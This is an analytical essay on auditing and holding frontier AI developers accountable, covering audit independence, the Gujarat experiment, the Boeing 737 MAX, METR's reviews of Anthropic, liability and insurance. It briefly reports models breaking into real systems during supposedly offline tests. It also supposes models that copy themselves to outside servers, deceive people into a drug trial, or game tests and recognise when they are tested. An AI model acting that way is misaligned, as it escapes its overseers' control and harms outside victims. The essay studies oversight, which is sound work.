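In first-party review, the developer's own staff examine the product. They know it better than anyone and can look at everything, but they work for managers who want to sell it. A tester may delay a launch by reporting a serious fault but face no consequences for missing one.

If the developer chooses and pays a contractor instead, the review is second-party. The contractor may have useful experience from other companies, but it also wants repeat business, and lenient contractors get more work if clients prefer lenient reports.

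Under third-party review, someone other than the developer chooses the examiner. A regulator might assign an auditor from an approved list and pay it from a levy on the industry. The auditor's next appointment then depends on the regulator's opinion of its work, which the regulator can't judge well unless it checks some of the results.

The regulator's own officials can also do the work. They have legal powers and no client to please, but they may lack expertise.

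| Review | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who receives the findings | What the examiner loses by being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | The developer | The developer | The developer's managers | Little, unless the fault becomes public |
| Second-party | The developer | The developer | The developer, and often the regulator | Reputation, if anyone finds out |
| Third-party | A regulator or other independent body | A central fund or public budget | The regulator | Future appointments, if anyone checks |
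| Regulator's own | The regulator | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | The officials who decide | Public trust, mostly after visible harm |

People often call any outside examiner a "third party", even one the developer hired. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) use the term this way in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly, so by the definitions above almost all commercial auditing is second-party review. Their experiment tested what happens when a regulator changes this arrangement.

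### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution board. The plant hires and pays the auditor. The safeguards on paper included a limit of three consecutive years with the same plant and a rule that auditors could lose their licence for false reports.

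Nobody trusted the audit results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors must have skipped some measurements.

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the board on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and randomly selected 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

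- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

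Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

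Under the old system, 44.3 per cent of readings should have shown a violation. Auditors hid about 65 per cent of these violations, equal to 28.8 per cent of all readings. Under the new system, they hid about 14 per cent of violations. Both estimates assume that auditors seldom reported violations that had not occurred. The share of flaws caught, as used in the earlier release calculation, therefore rose from about 35 to 86 per cent, although the auditors used the same instruments as before.

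The pattern of false readings suggests fabrication rather than carelessness. Under the old system, auditors reported particulate readings just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, for 73 per cent of plants. Back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. The new system reduced this bunching but didn't end it. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come merely from honest firms joining the scheme.

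About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up their waste water. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. Accurate reports gave only the worst polluters much to fear, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit.

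The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on honesty. A few control plants with very high readings account for part of the difference in emissions, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks it to about 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers had reason to think the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had a record of violations. They estimated benefits of about $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

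Because every treated plant got the whole package, the trial can't separate the effects of its parts. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. The researchers think the parts also depend on one another. An auditor who faced no back-checks could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned. In a longer trial, the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

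### When there is no pollution meter

In Gujarat, anyone who doubted a reading could take another sample. For many of the risks from frontier AI, there is no equivalent check. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on behavioural tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that plans to "audit" and "verify" safety have developed faster than the science.

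The lesson about bias applies at least as strongly here. Gujarat's auditors skewed their reports even though a second sample could expose them, and an examiner whose opinion nobody can check risks less by being lenient. A regulator can assign examiners at random and pay them centrally even when no instrument can measure what they are judging.

The accuracy bonus is much harder to copy. Without an independent measure of the truth, a regulator could only reward an examiner for agreeing with a second examiner. If both used the same faulty test, they would earn the bonus for the same wrong answer, while an examiner who found a real danger that the other had missed would lose it. Better incentives might therefore make examiners report what they believe about catastrophic risk, but the Gujarat experiment can't show that their judgements would be accurate.

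Much of what an AI developer says about safety is easier to check than that. An examiner can establish whether a safeguard was switched on, whether the company tested the same version it released, and whether its incident records are complete. A second examiner can repeat this work, as the colleges did. Planted flaws can also show how well an examiner searches. The likelihood of a disaster remains a matter of judgement, and a regulator can do little more than compare the reasoning of several examiners who don't depend on the developer.

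### Choosing between public and private examiners

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine regimes to see when governments do the examining themselves. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cyber security at nuclear plants, on the power grid and at defence contractors. All are American except the European one for online platforms. For each, they recorded who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

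In their method for choosing an examiner, the regulator first asks how critical the audit is. This depends on the potential harm to outsiders, the uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying the developer's claims and the sensitivity of the information. If these are high, independence matters most, so the examiner should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. Developers should choose their own auditors only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

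The next step is to ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms are better suited to large numbers of routine audits, because public bodies are slow to expand. For example, there are too many radio devices for officials to test, and a faulty one seldom does much damage, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the government supervises the auditors. In the last step, the regulator assigns each task to the type of examiner best suited to it.

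Stein and colleagues therefore divide the work for frontier AI between private firms and public bodies. Private firms could audit a developer's management and most of its security, and could run standard tests that need only a model's outputs. Public bodies should take part directly in tests for critical dangers, especially tests that require access to a model's internals or to information useful for making weapons. They would need their own technical staff to do this. For comparison, more than 70 per cent of the FDA's auditing staff for medical devices are technical specialists.

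One estimate of how many people an AI regulator would need scales the staff of existing public bodies to the size of the American AI industry, which it puts at $25 billion in 2024.

| Regime | Public auditing staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cyber security | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cyber security | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
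| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI proves as critical as aviation or nuclear power. They acknowledge that their scaling is crude. The highest figure comes from multiplying a staff of 40 by as much as 50, and the method would double the number of examiners if AI companies doubled their prices. Their other estimate is more useful: investigating a single threat might take up to a dozen people. A regulator investigating ten threats at each of five developers at once would need up to 600 people, so "hundreds" is at least plausible.

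A more serious weakness of the three-step method is that Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. They found that governments tend to be more involved where an audit is more critical, and they assumed that a regime is effective when its examiners suit its risks. They also describe public bodies as heavily involved in every stage of aviation safety, yet one of the best-known failures of oversight occurred in aviation.

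### Boeing certifies its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, but American law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers inside a company, who reported to the agency. Under a scheme introduced in 2005, a company can instead run a certification unit and manage the unit's members. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people when it worked on the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it.

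The MAX had new software, called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it act on a single sensor. Key FAA officials didn't know this. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

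An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the delegated engineers who responded, 39 per cent reported undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about MCAS.

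Much of this certification was first-party review carrying the government's authority, because the manufacturer chose, paid and managed the examiners who did it. Passengers and foreign regulators had reason to think the FAA had examined the aircraft more thoroughly than it had.

Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. The FAA had relied on company engineers for decades, and when the first MAX crashed, American passenger airlines had gone more than nine years without a major fatal accident. No agency could employ a specialist for every part of an airliner, so regulators have to delegate some work. But to delegate only routine work, a regulator must know which work is routine, and it often has to learn that from the developer. MCAS, for example, looked like a small change to a familiar aircraft.

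A regulator that lacks expertise therefore depends on the companies it oversees. Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry instead of the public, is a separate danger. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get the regulation they want, since a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each lose a little. Officials may also hope to work for those companies, or come to share their outlook.

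Measures against one of these problems can worsen the other. Hiring engineers from the industry brings in expertise along with personal ties, and long bans on moving between regulator and industry reduce the number of experts who will take the job. The conflict is especially awkward in frontier AI, where few people outside the leading developers have worked on the most advanced models. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to company units, but required it to approve their individual members and prohibited companies from interfering with them. That seems a sensible compromise for a mature technology whose regulator can still judge an engineer's work. An AI regulator without that ability would gain less from approving individual engineers.

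### From a model's outputs to a company's records

Even an expert with no conflict of interest can miss a fault if the developer controls what the expert may see. Specialists distinguish levels of access to an AI system by how much of the model's inner workings an examiner can see, and separately consider what the examiner can learn about the company that develops it.

| Access | What an examiner can do | What may stay hidden |
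|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | Send requests and judge the answers | Abilities behind a refusal, and the reasons for an answer |
| Partial internals ("grey-box") | For example, see the probabilities behind each word, or test a version without safety filters | Most of the computation inside the model |
| Full internals ("white-box") | Read and alter the model's weights and inspect its internal activity | How the company trains, uses and guards the model |
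| Records, staff and premises | Read training and incident records, interview employees and inspect security | Whatever nobody wrote down or will admit |

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous virus. An examiner who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model is able to explain it. An examiner with access to a version without filters can repeat the request there. An examiner with the weights can train the model a little further to see whether the ability appears, search automatically for requests that get round the refusal, and look for internal signs that the model recognises a test. None of these methods is certain to find a hidden ability, but each rules out some explanations for the refusal.

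Some failures occur outside the model itself. The AI company Anthropic introduced filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that contractors used its models without them until April 2026. An outsider testing the public product could have found no fault in the filters. The gap was visible in Anthropic's own records, and the company disclosed it in its *Risk Report* (2026).

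Preparing records for an outsider can reveal faults before the outsider sees them, just as companies often find their own errors while preparing their books for an audit. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, then noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

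Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access. Stolen weights can't be recalled, and a list of a model's weaknesses would help an attacker. Stein and colleagues suggest security clearances for examiners who study the internals of highly capable models. In other industries, a few members of an audit team can read sensitive papers on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. These arrangements take time and money, but they address the risk of leaks without making examiners rely on the developer's summary.

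### How much assurance an audit gives

Readers of an audit report rarely know how much the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell them. The levels rate how much confidence an audit can justify, based on the auditor's access, how much it has to take on trust, and whether it examined one system or the whole company.

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
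- Level 2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it takes in risks across the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Level 3 goes further in the same direction. Neither the technology nor the organisations needed for it exist yet.
- Level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

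If auditors cannot yet rule out significant deception, a favourable audit of a frontier developer still depends partly on the developer's honesty. Nobody could currently supply level 4 if a regulator required it.

The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. They would also cover models a company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company prefers. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. To protect independence, the proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

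Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor, but they don't require one before audits begin. This is a large gap, because in Gujarat licences and limits on repeat business failed to keep auditors honest while the plants still hired and paid them. The closest thing to a back-check in the proposal is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that supervises the accountants of public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

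Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly because they doubt that governments can keep up with the technology. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and could benefit from a larger market for audits. Stein and colleagues would give public bodies more of the critical testing. A government could combine the two approaches by letting private auditors do most of the work and having its own experts repeat a random sample of it, but it would still need staff with the skills to do this.

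### What METR learned from withheld material

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how much access can change an outsider's judgement. In an August 2026 report on the models it had as of 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if it occurred.

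Anthropic published a redacted version of its Risk Report and gave METR the internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

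The withheld examples did not change the overall rating, but they changed how long anyone should rely on it. If the risk is low because of good monitoring, the rating might hold for a more capable model with the same monitoring, but if it is low because the models aren't capable enough to do much harm, the rating lapses when a more capable one arrives. Someone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in the safeguards and no way of knowing it.

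This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report, so they depended on what Anthropic chose to include. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented, but readers know this only because METR told them. If a company vetoes publication, there is no public review to disclose the veto.

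Later reviews had better terms. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that evaluators could examine the evidence on the public's behalf. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

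For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR received extensive data from Anthropic beyond the report itself. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Letting a reviewer say that something important is missing reveals very little of a developer's confidential information, and it prevents a redacted report from looking complete.

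Critics doubt that any of this amounts to independent oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points to METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

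METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which suggests it doesn't simply approve what the company does. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially, which would remove the strongest incentive Gujarat's auditors had to lie. But Anthropic chose its examiner and set the terms of access. Six people are also far fewer than the hundreds Stein and colleagues think a public body would need, though those hundreds would cover a whole industry. Gyges is plainly right about authority. METR can tell the public that a safeguard is weak, but it can't order Anthropic to fix it or hold back a model.

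## Customer choice, liability and insurance

An outside reviewer's report changes a company's conduct only if someone penalizes the company for the faults it describes. Regulators can do that with fines and bans. Without waiting for a regulator, customers can leave, victims can sue, and insurers can charge more or refuse cover. These private sanctions are attractive for frontier AI because they cost the state little and don't require an agency that understands the technology.

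### When losing customers makes a seller careful

Customers discipline a careless seller if they can judge a product's safety, would suffer the harm themselves and can easily buy from someone else. Household appliances come close to meeting these conditions. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) notes that manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, to certify their products, which gives it a reason to be lenient. He argues that the arrangement still works because the person who buys a kettle is usually the person it would burn, so customers want a mark they can trust.

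Users of AI can judge some faults, as when a programmer notices that a model writes broken code. But nobody can tell from using a chatbot how well its developer protects the model's weights, or whether the model would help a terrorist. Brundage and colleagues write that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a safety test or show whether the company softened or withheld bad results. In the economic models reviewed in Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), sellers tend to take less care when customers are less able to see how careful they are.

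Frontier AI fits the model worst on the question of who suffers the harm. Trout separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. If an AI coding tool introduces a bug that shuts down its user's systems, the user will complain and may leave. If an AI model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits cybercrimes, the victims are not customers, and the AI model has no customers yet who could leave. Some customers, such as criminals, prefer weak safeguards because they want an AI model that doesn't refuse their requests.

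Switching models is easy for someone who uses a chatbot through a website, but harder for a business that has built its software around one model. Switching helps only if a rival is safer. If all the leading models share a fault, customers can avoid it only by giving up the technology.

### What restaurant hygiene grades achieved

Restaurants are a much more favourable setting for customer choice. Diners themselves get the food poisoning, and they can often go to another restaurant nearby, but they can't see the kitchen. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing standard hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows.

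Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection scores, tax records and hospital admissions to measure the effects of restaurant hygiene grade cards. Inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, revenue had not responded to hygiene, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned about 5 per cent more than it would have with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent relative to the rest of California. Of these results, the fall in admissions is the strongest evidence that hygiene improved, because inspectors could have raised the scores by grading more generously.

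The study became a standard argument for disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grades since it was published. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates over adopting grades and found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61 per cent of them.

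Ho and his colleagues at first accepted the result and planned a trial in Seattle around it, until they saw how erratically hospital admissions for food-borne illness vary. They then extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s, and it was fading when Los Angeles introduced the grades. Between 1995–97 and 1998–99, food-borne admissions fell by about 17 per cent in Los Angeles, and by the same amount in other Southern Californian counties that had not introduced grades.

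The original statistical model also wrongly assumed that food-borne illness outside Los Angeles followed the same trend as other digestive disorders. With Southern California as the comparison, dropping that assumption changed the estimated effect from a fall of about 24 per cent to roughly zero.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, defended their result for the comparison with central and northern California but agreed that it was insignificant for the comparison with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation, because the grades would have had to help restaurants that never displayed them as much as those that did.

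Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Other evidence also suggests that customers respond to scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on Yelp in San Francisco cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to the others. But without the illness result, it is again possible that inspectors became more generous with their scores. Ho had already studied more than 700,000 inspections for *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much for its grades to be reliable. A safety grade for AI would be based on less agreed science than a kitchen inspection is.

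### Large buyers and public procurement

A bank, a hospital group or a government can ask for confidential test results, run its own tests and write safety conditions into the contract, which an individual customer can't do. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. They also want government contracts to require explicit insurance for AI-related risks.

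Purchasing rules can serve as a basis for general ones. In 1964, Congress told the US government's purchasing agency to set safety standards for the cars it bought. Two years later, Congress passed a law requiring safety standards for all new cars, and the first of those standards drew on the purchasing ones.

However, large buyers protect themselves first. A bank will ask whether a model might leak its data, but has less reason to ask whether the same model helps criminals attack someone else. Governments have more reason to care about harm to third parties, though their purchasing departments also want capable systems at low prices. A developer that dislikes a buyer's conditions can also turn down the contract.

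### Liability or safety regulation

People who aren't a company's customers can't influence it by refusing to buy its product, but they can sue if the product harms them. Liability, the legal duty to compensate those one has harmed, makes the company pay for their injuries. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation.

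| Consideration | Favours liability | Favours regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more | The regulator knows more |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | The harm may exceed its assets |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can identify who hurt them | Harm is scattered, delayed or hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts have few cases | Routine checks cost less than many lawsuits |

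Frontier AI developers understand their models better than any agency does, which is a reason to favour liability. But victims usually have to prove negligence, which requires some of the same knowledge. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that, under American law, victims must identify a reasonable precaution, other than not building the model, that would have prevented the injury.

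Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already do this for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The company then has to work out for itself which precautions are worthwhile. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) objects that many victims already have health or other insurance, so wider liability would make the public pay for the same cover again through higher prices. The objection is stronger for routine injuries than for disasters that ordinary policies don't cover.

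An AI developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the type of harm. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, mention seven families who sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Such families know which product was involved, but the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own computers.

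Administrative cost favours liability, because courts act only after someone is hurt. For an irreversible harm, that saving is also the problem.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows why neither tool is enough alone. A regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so a uniform rule will be too lax for some and too strict for others. Liability adjusts to each company's risk, but it deters less when a company might escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better, because the rule sets a minimum and liability gives unusually dangerous companies a reason to do more.

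### A company that cannot pay

Suppose an AI company with assets of $20 billion has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $200 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm.

Suppose a precaution costing $300 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. Society would gain because the expected harm would fall by $1 billion, but the company would lose money because its expected liability would fall by only $100 million. If victims had only a 50 per cent chance of winning their case, the company's saving would be just $50 million.

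In general, let *A* be the company's assets, *H* the harm, *s* the chance that victims sue successfully and Δ*p* the reduction in the chance of disaster. A company interested only in money takes a precaution costing *c* if

*c* < Δ*p* × *s* × min(*H*, *A*).

Under the formula, such a company also gains nothing from making a disaster smaller unless the harm falls below its assets. An emergency shutdown system that cut the harm from $200 billion to $50 billion would spare the public $150 billion, but the company would still lose everything.

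However, the risk of bankruptcy can also encourage precautions. Trout describes an argument by the economist Randolph Beard that precautions are cheaper for a company that goes bankrupt, because the money it spends on them would otherwise have gone to its victims. Shavell notes that this effect matters less as accidents become rarer, so it does little to encourage precautions against unlikely catastrophes.

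The larger the harm, the fewer AI developers could pay for it. Trout takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. By his 2025 estimates, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay a claim of that size, while many start-ups would go bankrupt. No company could pay for harm on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion according to an estimate Weil cites.

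Trout also doubts that limited assets are the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but if he is right, liability itself will influence them less than Shavell's theory implies.

### Making companies pay for near misses

If a company couldn't pay for a catastrophe, courts could charge it for the risk beforehand. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes doing this through punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation. A court would award them when an AI system caused a smaller accident related to a possible catastrophe. One example is a system that deceives or coerces people into joining a drug trial it runs. The injured patients could sue, and their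 injuries would be a sign that the system might do much worse.

Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive award to one victim is

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm the company should have expected to cause. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *E*ₐ is the average of that measure over all compensable injuries. The last ratio gives larger awards for accidents closely related to the catastrophe. Without it, a company could save money by preventing small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the larger danger in place.

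In the earlier example, victims of a disaster could never recover $180 billion of their losses. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100, *N* is $1.8 billion. Suppose the company also has a 1 in 10 chance of a related accident costing $1 billion, so that *C*ₜ is $100 million. If that accident happens, the victims' loss is ten times *C*ₜ, so they receive punitive damages of ten times *N*, or $18 billion. Since the chance of the accident is 1 in 10, the company's expected punitive payment is $1.8 billion, which equals *N*.

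But if the smaller accident has only a 1 in 100 chance, the award has to be $180 billion, and the company can't pay that either. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly where warning accidents are rare. He also suggests that courts could estimate *C*ₜ from the harm a system has actually done, but then the award in the first case would be $1.8 billion one time in ten, so on average the company would pay a tenth of what it should.

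Estimating *N* is harder still. Weil suggests listing the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then testing whether the model could carry out each one and how likely it would be to do so. The total would be a lower bound, because examiners will miss some possibilities. If one expert witness put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, their figures for the award would differ by a factor of 100. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, correctly replies that this difficulty isn't unique to liability. But a jury has to settle on a sum even when experts disagree, whereas a regulator can hold back the product.

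American law would need to change as well. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

### Compulsory insurance

Another solution is to require developers to buy insurance against the harm they might cause. A company that expects to go bankrupt in a disaster has little reason to buy it voluntarily. If the law requires it, the company pays part of the cost of its risk every year through the premium.

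In the example, $20 billion of cover would cost about $200 million a year plus the insurer's expenses. If the company took the precaution and the insurer could verify it, the premium would fall by about $100 million. If the company also stood to lose $20 billion of its own for harm above the insured amount, the precaution would save it another $100 million. The total saving would still be less than the precaution's $300 million cost. The company and its insurers would together need at least $60 billion at stake for the precaution to be worthwhile.

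Weil prefers insurers to private auditors whom developers choose and pay, because an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the resulting claims. He notes that fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electricity was new and their money was at stake. Insurers could likewise employ AI specialists, monitor a developer after selling the policy, and make cover conditional on fixing problems.

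If a law forbade companies to train or release advanced models without insurance, they would in effect need an insurer's approval. The insurer, rather than a public official, would decide whether the evidence of safety was good enough. A regulator would still have to detect and stop uninsured developers, but that would be simpler than judging the models.

Weil argues that insurers could cover AI catastrophes despite having no record of them to base prices on, because they have insured satellites, computer networks and nuclear reactors without long records of losses. They could base premiums on a model's training compute, test results and uses, and charge more when they were unsure of the risk. Developers would then save money by making their systems easier to examine. A large new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

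These examples show that insurers will sell cover for new risks, but not that their first prices were accurate. Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect extreme risks. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer anyway, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the largest dangers.

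He also argues that stronger security, containment and monitoring reduce both insurable and uninsurable harm. That seems right for a developer whose poor containment causes frequent small incidents. The argument is less convincing for help with a biological weapon, which might produce no insurance claims before a disaster.

Reti and Weil suggest catastrophe bonds for some risks that ordinary insurance can't handle. Investors earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would bring in more capital, though investors would have the same difficulty judging the risk as insurers do.

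### The nuclear model

The United States addresses a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law that Congress has since amended. Each reactor operator first buys private insurance, worth about $500 million per site in 2024. If an accident costs more than that, all US operators must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors, the total comes to about $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any further harm. No American accident has yet required the shared payments.

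The liability cap makes nuclear power cheaper by leaving victims or taxpayers with the largest losses. The shared payments give each operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' reactors. But Trout notes that the scheme charges essentially flat rates, so an operator saves little by being safer. He also credits the scheme with bringing in more private insurance than the market would otherwise have provided.

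Weil proposes a similar pool for frontier AI, as does Benjamin Gil Friedman in an article for Lawfare. If five developers with $20 billion each shared liability for any disaster, victims of a $200 billion disaster could recover $100 billion instead of $20 billion. The developer that caused it would still lose only its own $20 billion, so its direct reason to be careful would not change. Any increase in care would have to come from pressure by the other developers. Each could go bankrupt because of a rival's carelessness, so they would want the right to inspect one another.

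A pool of AI developers would also be harder to define. Nuclear reactor operators are easy to identify, but a small company that publishes a model's weights could create a large risk while contributing almost nothing to the pool.

### Whether insurers reduce risk

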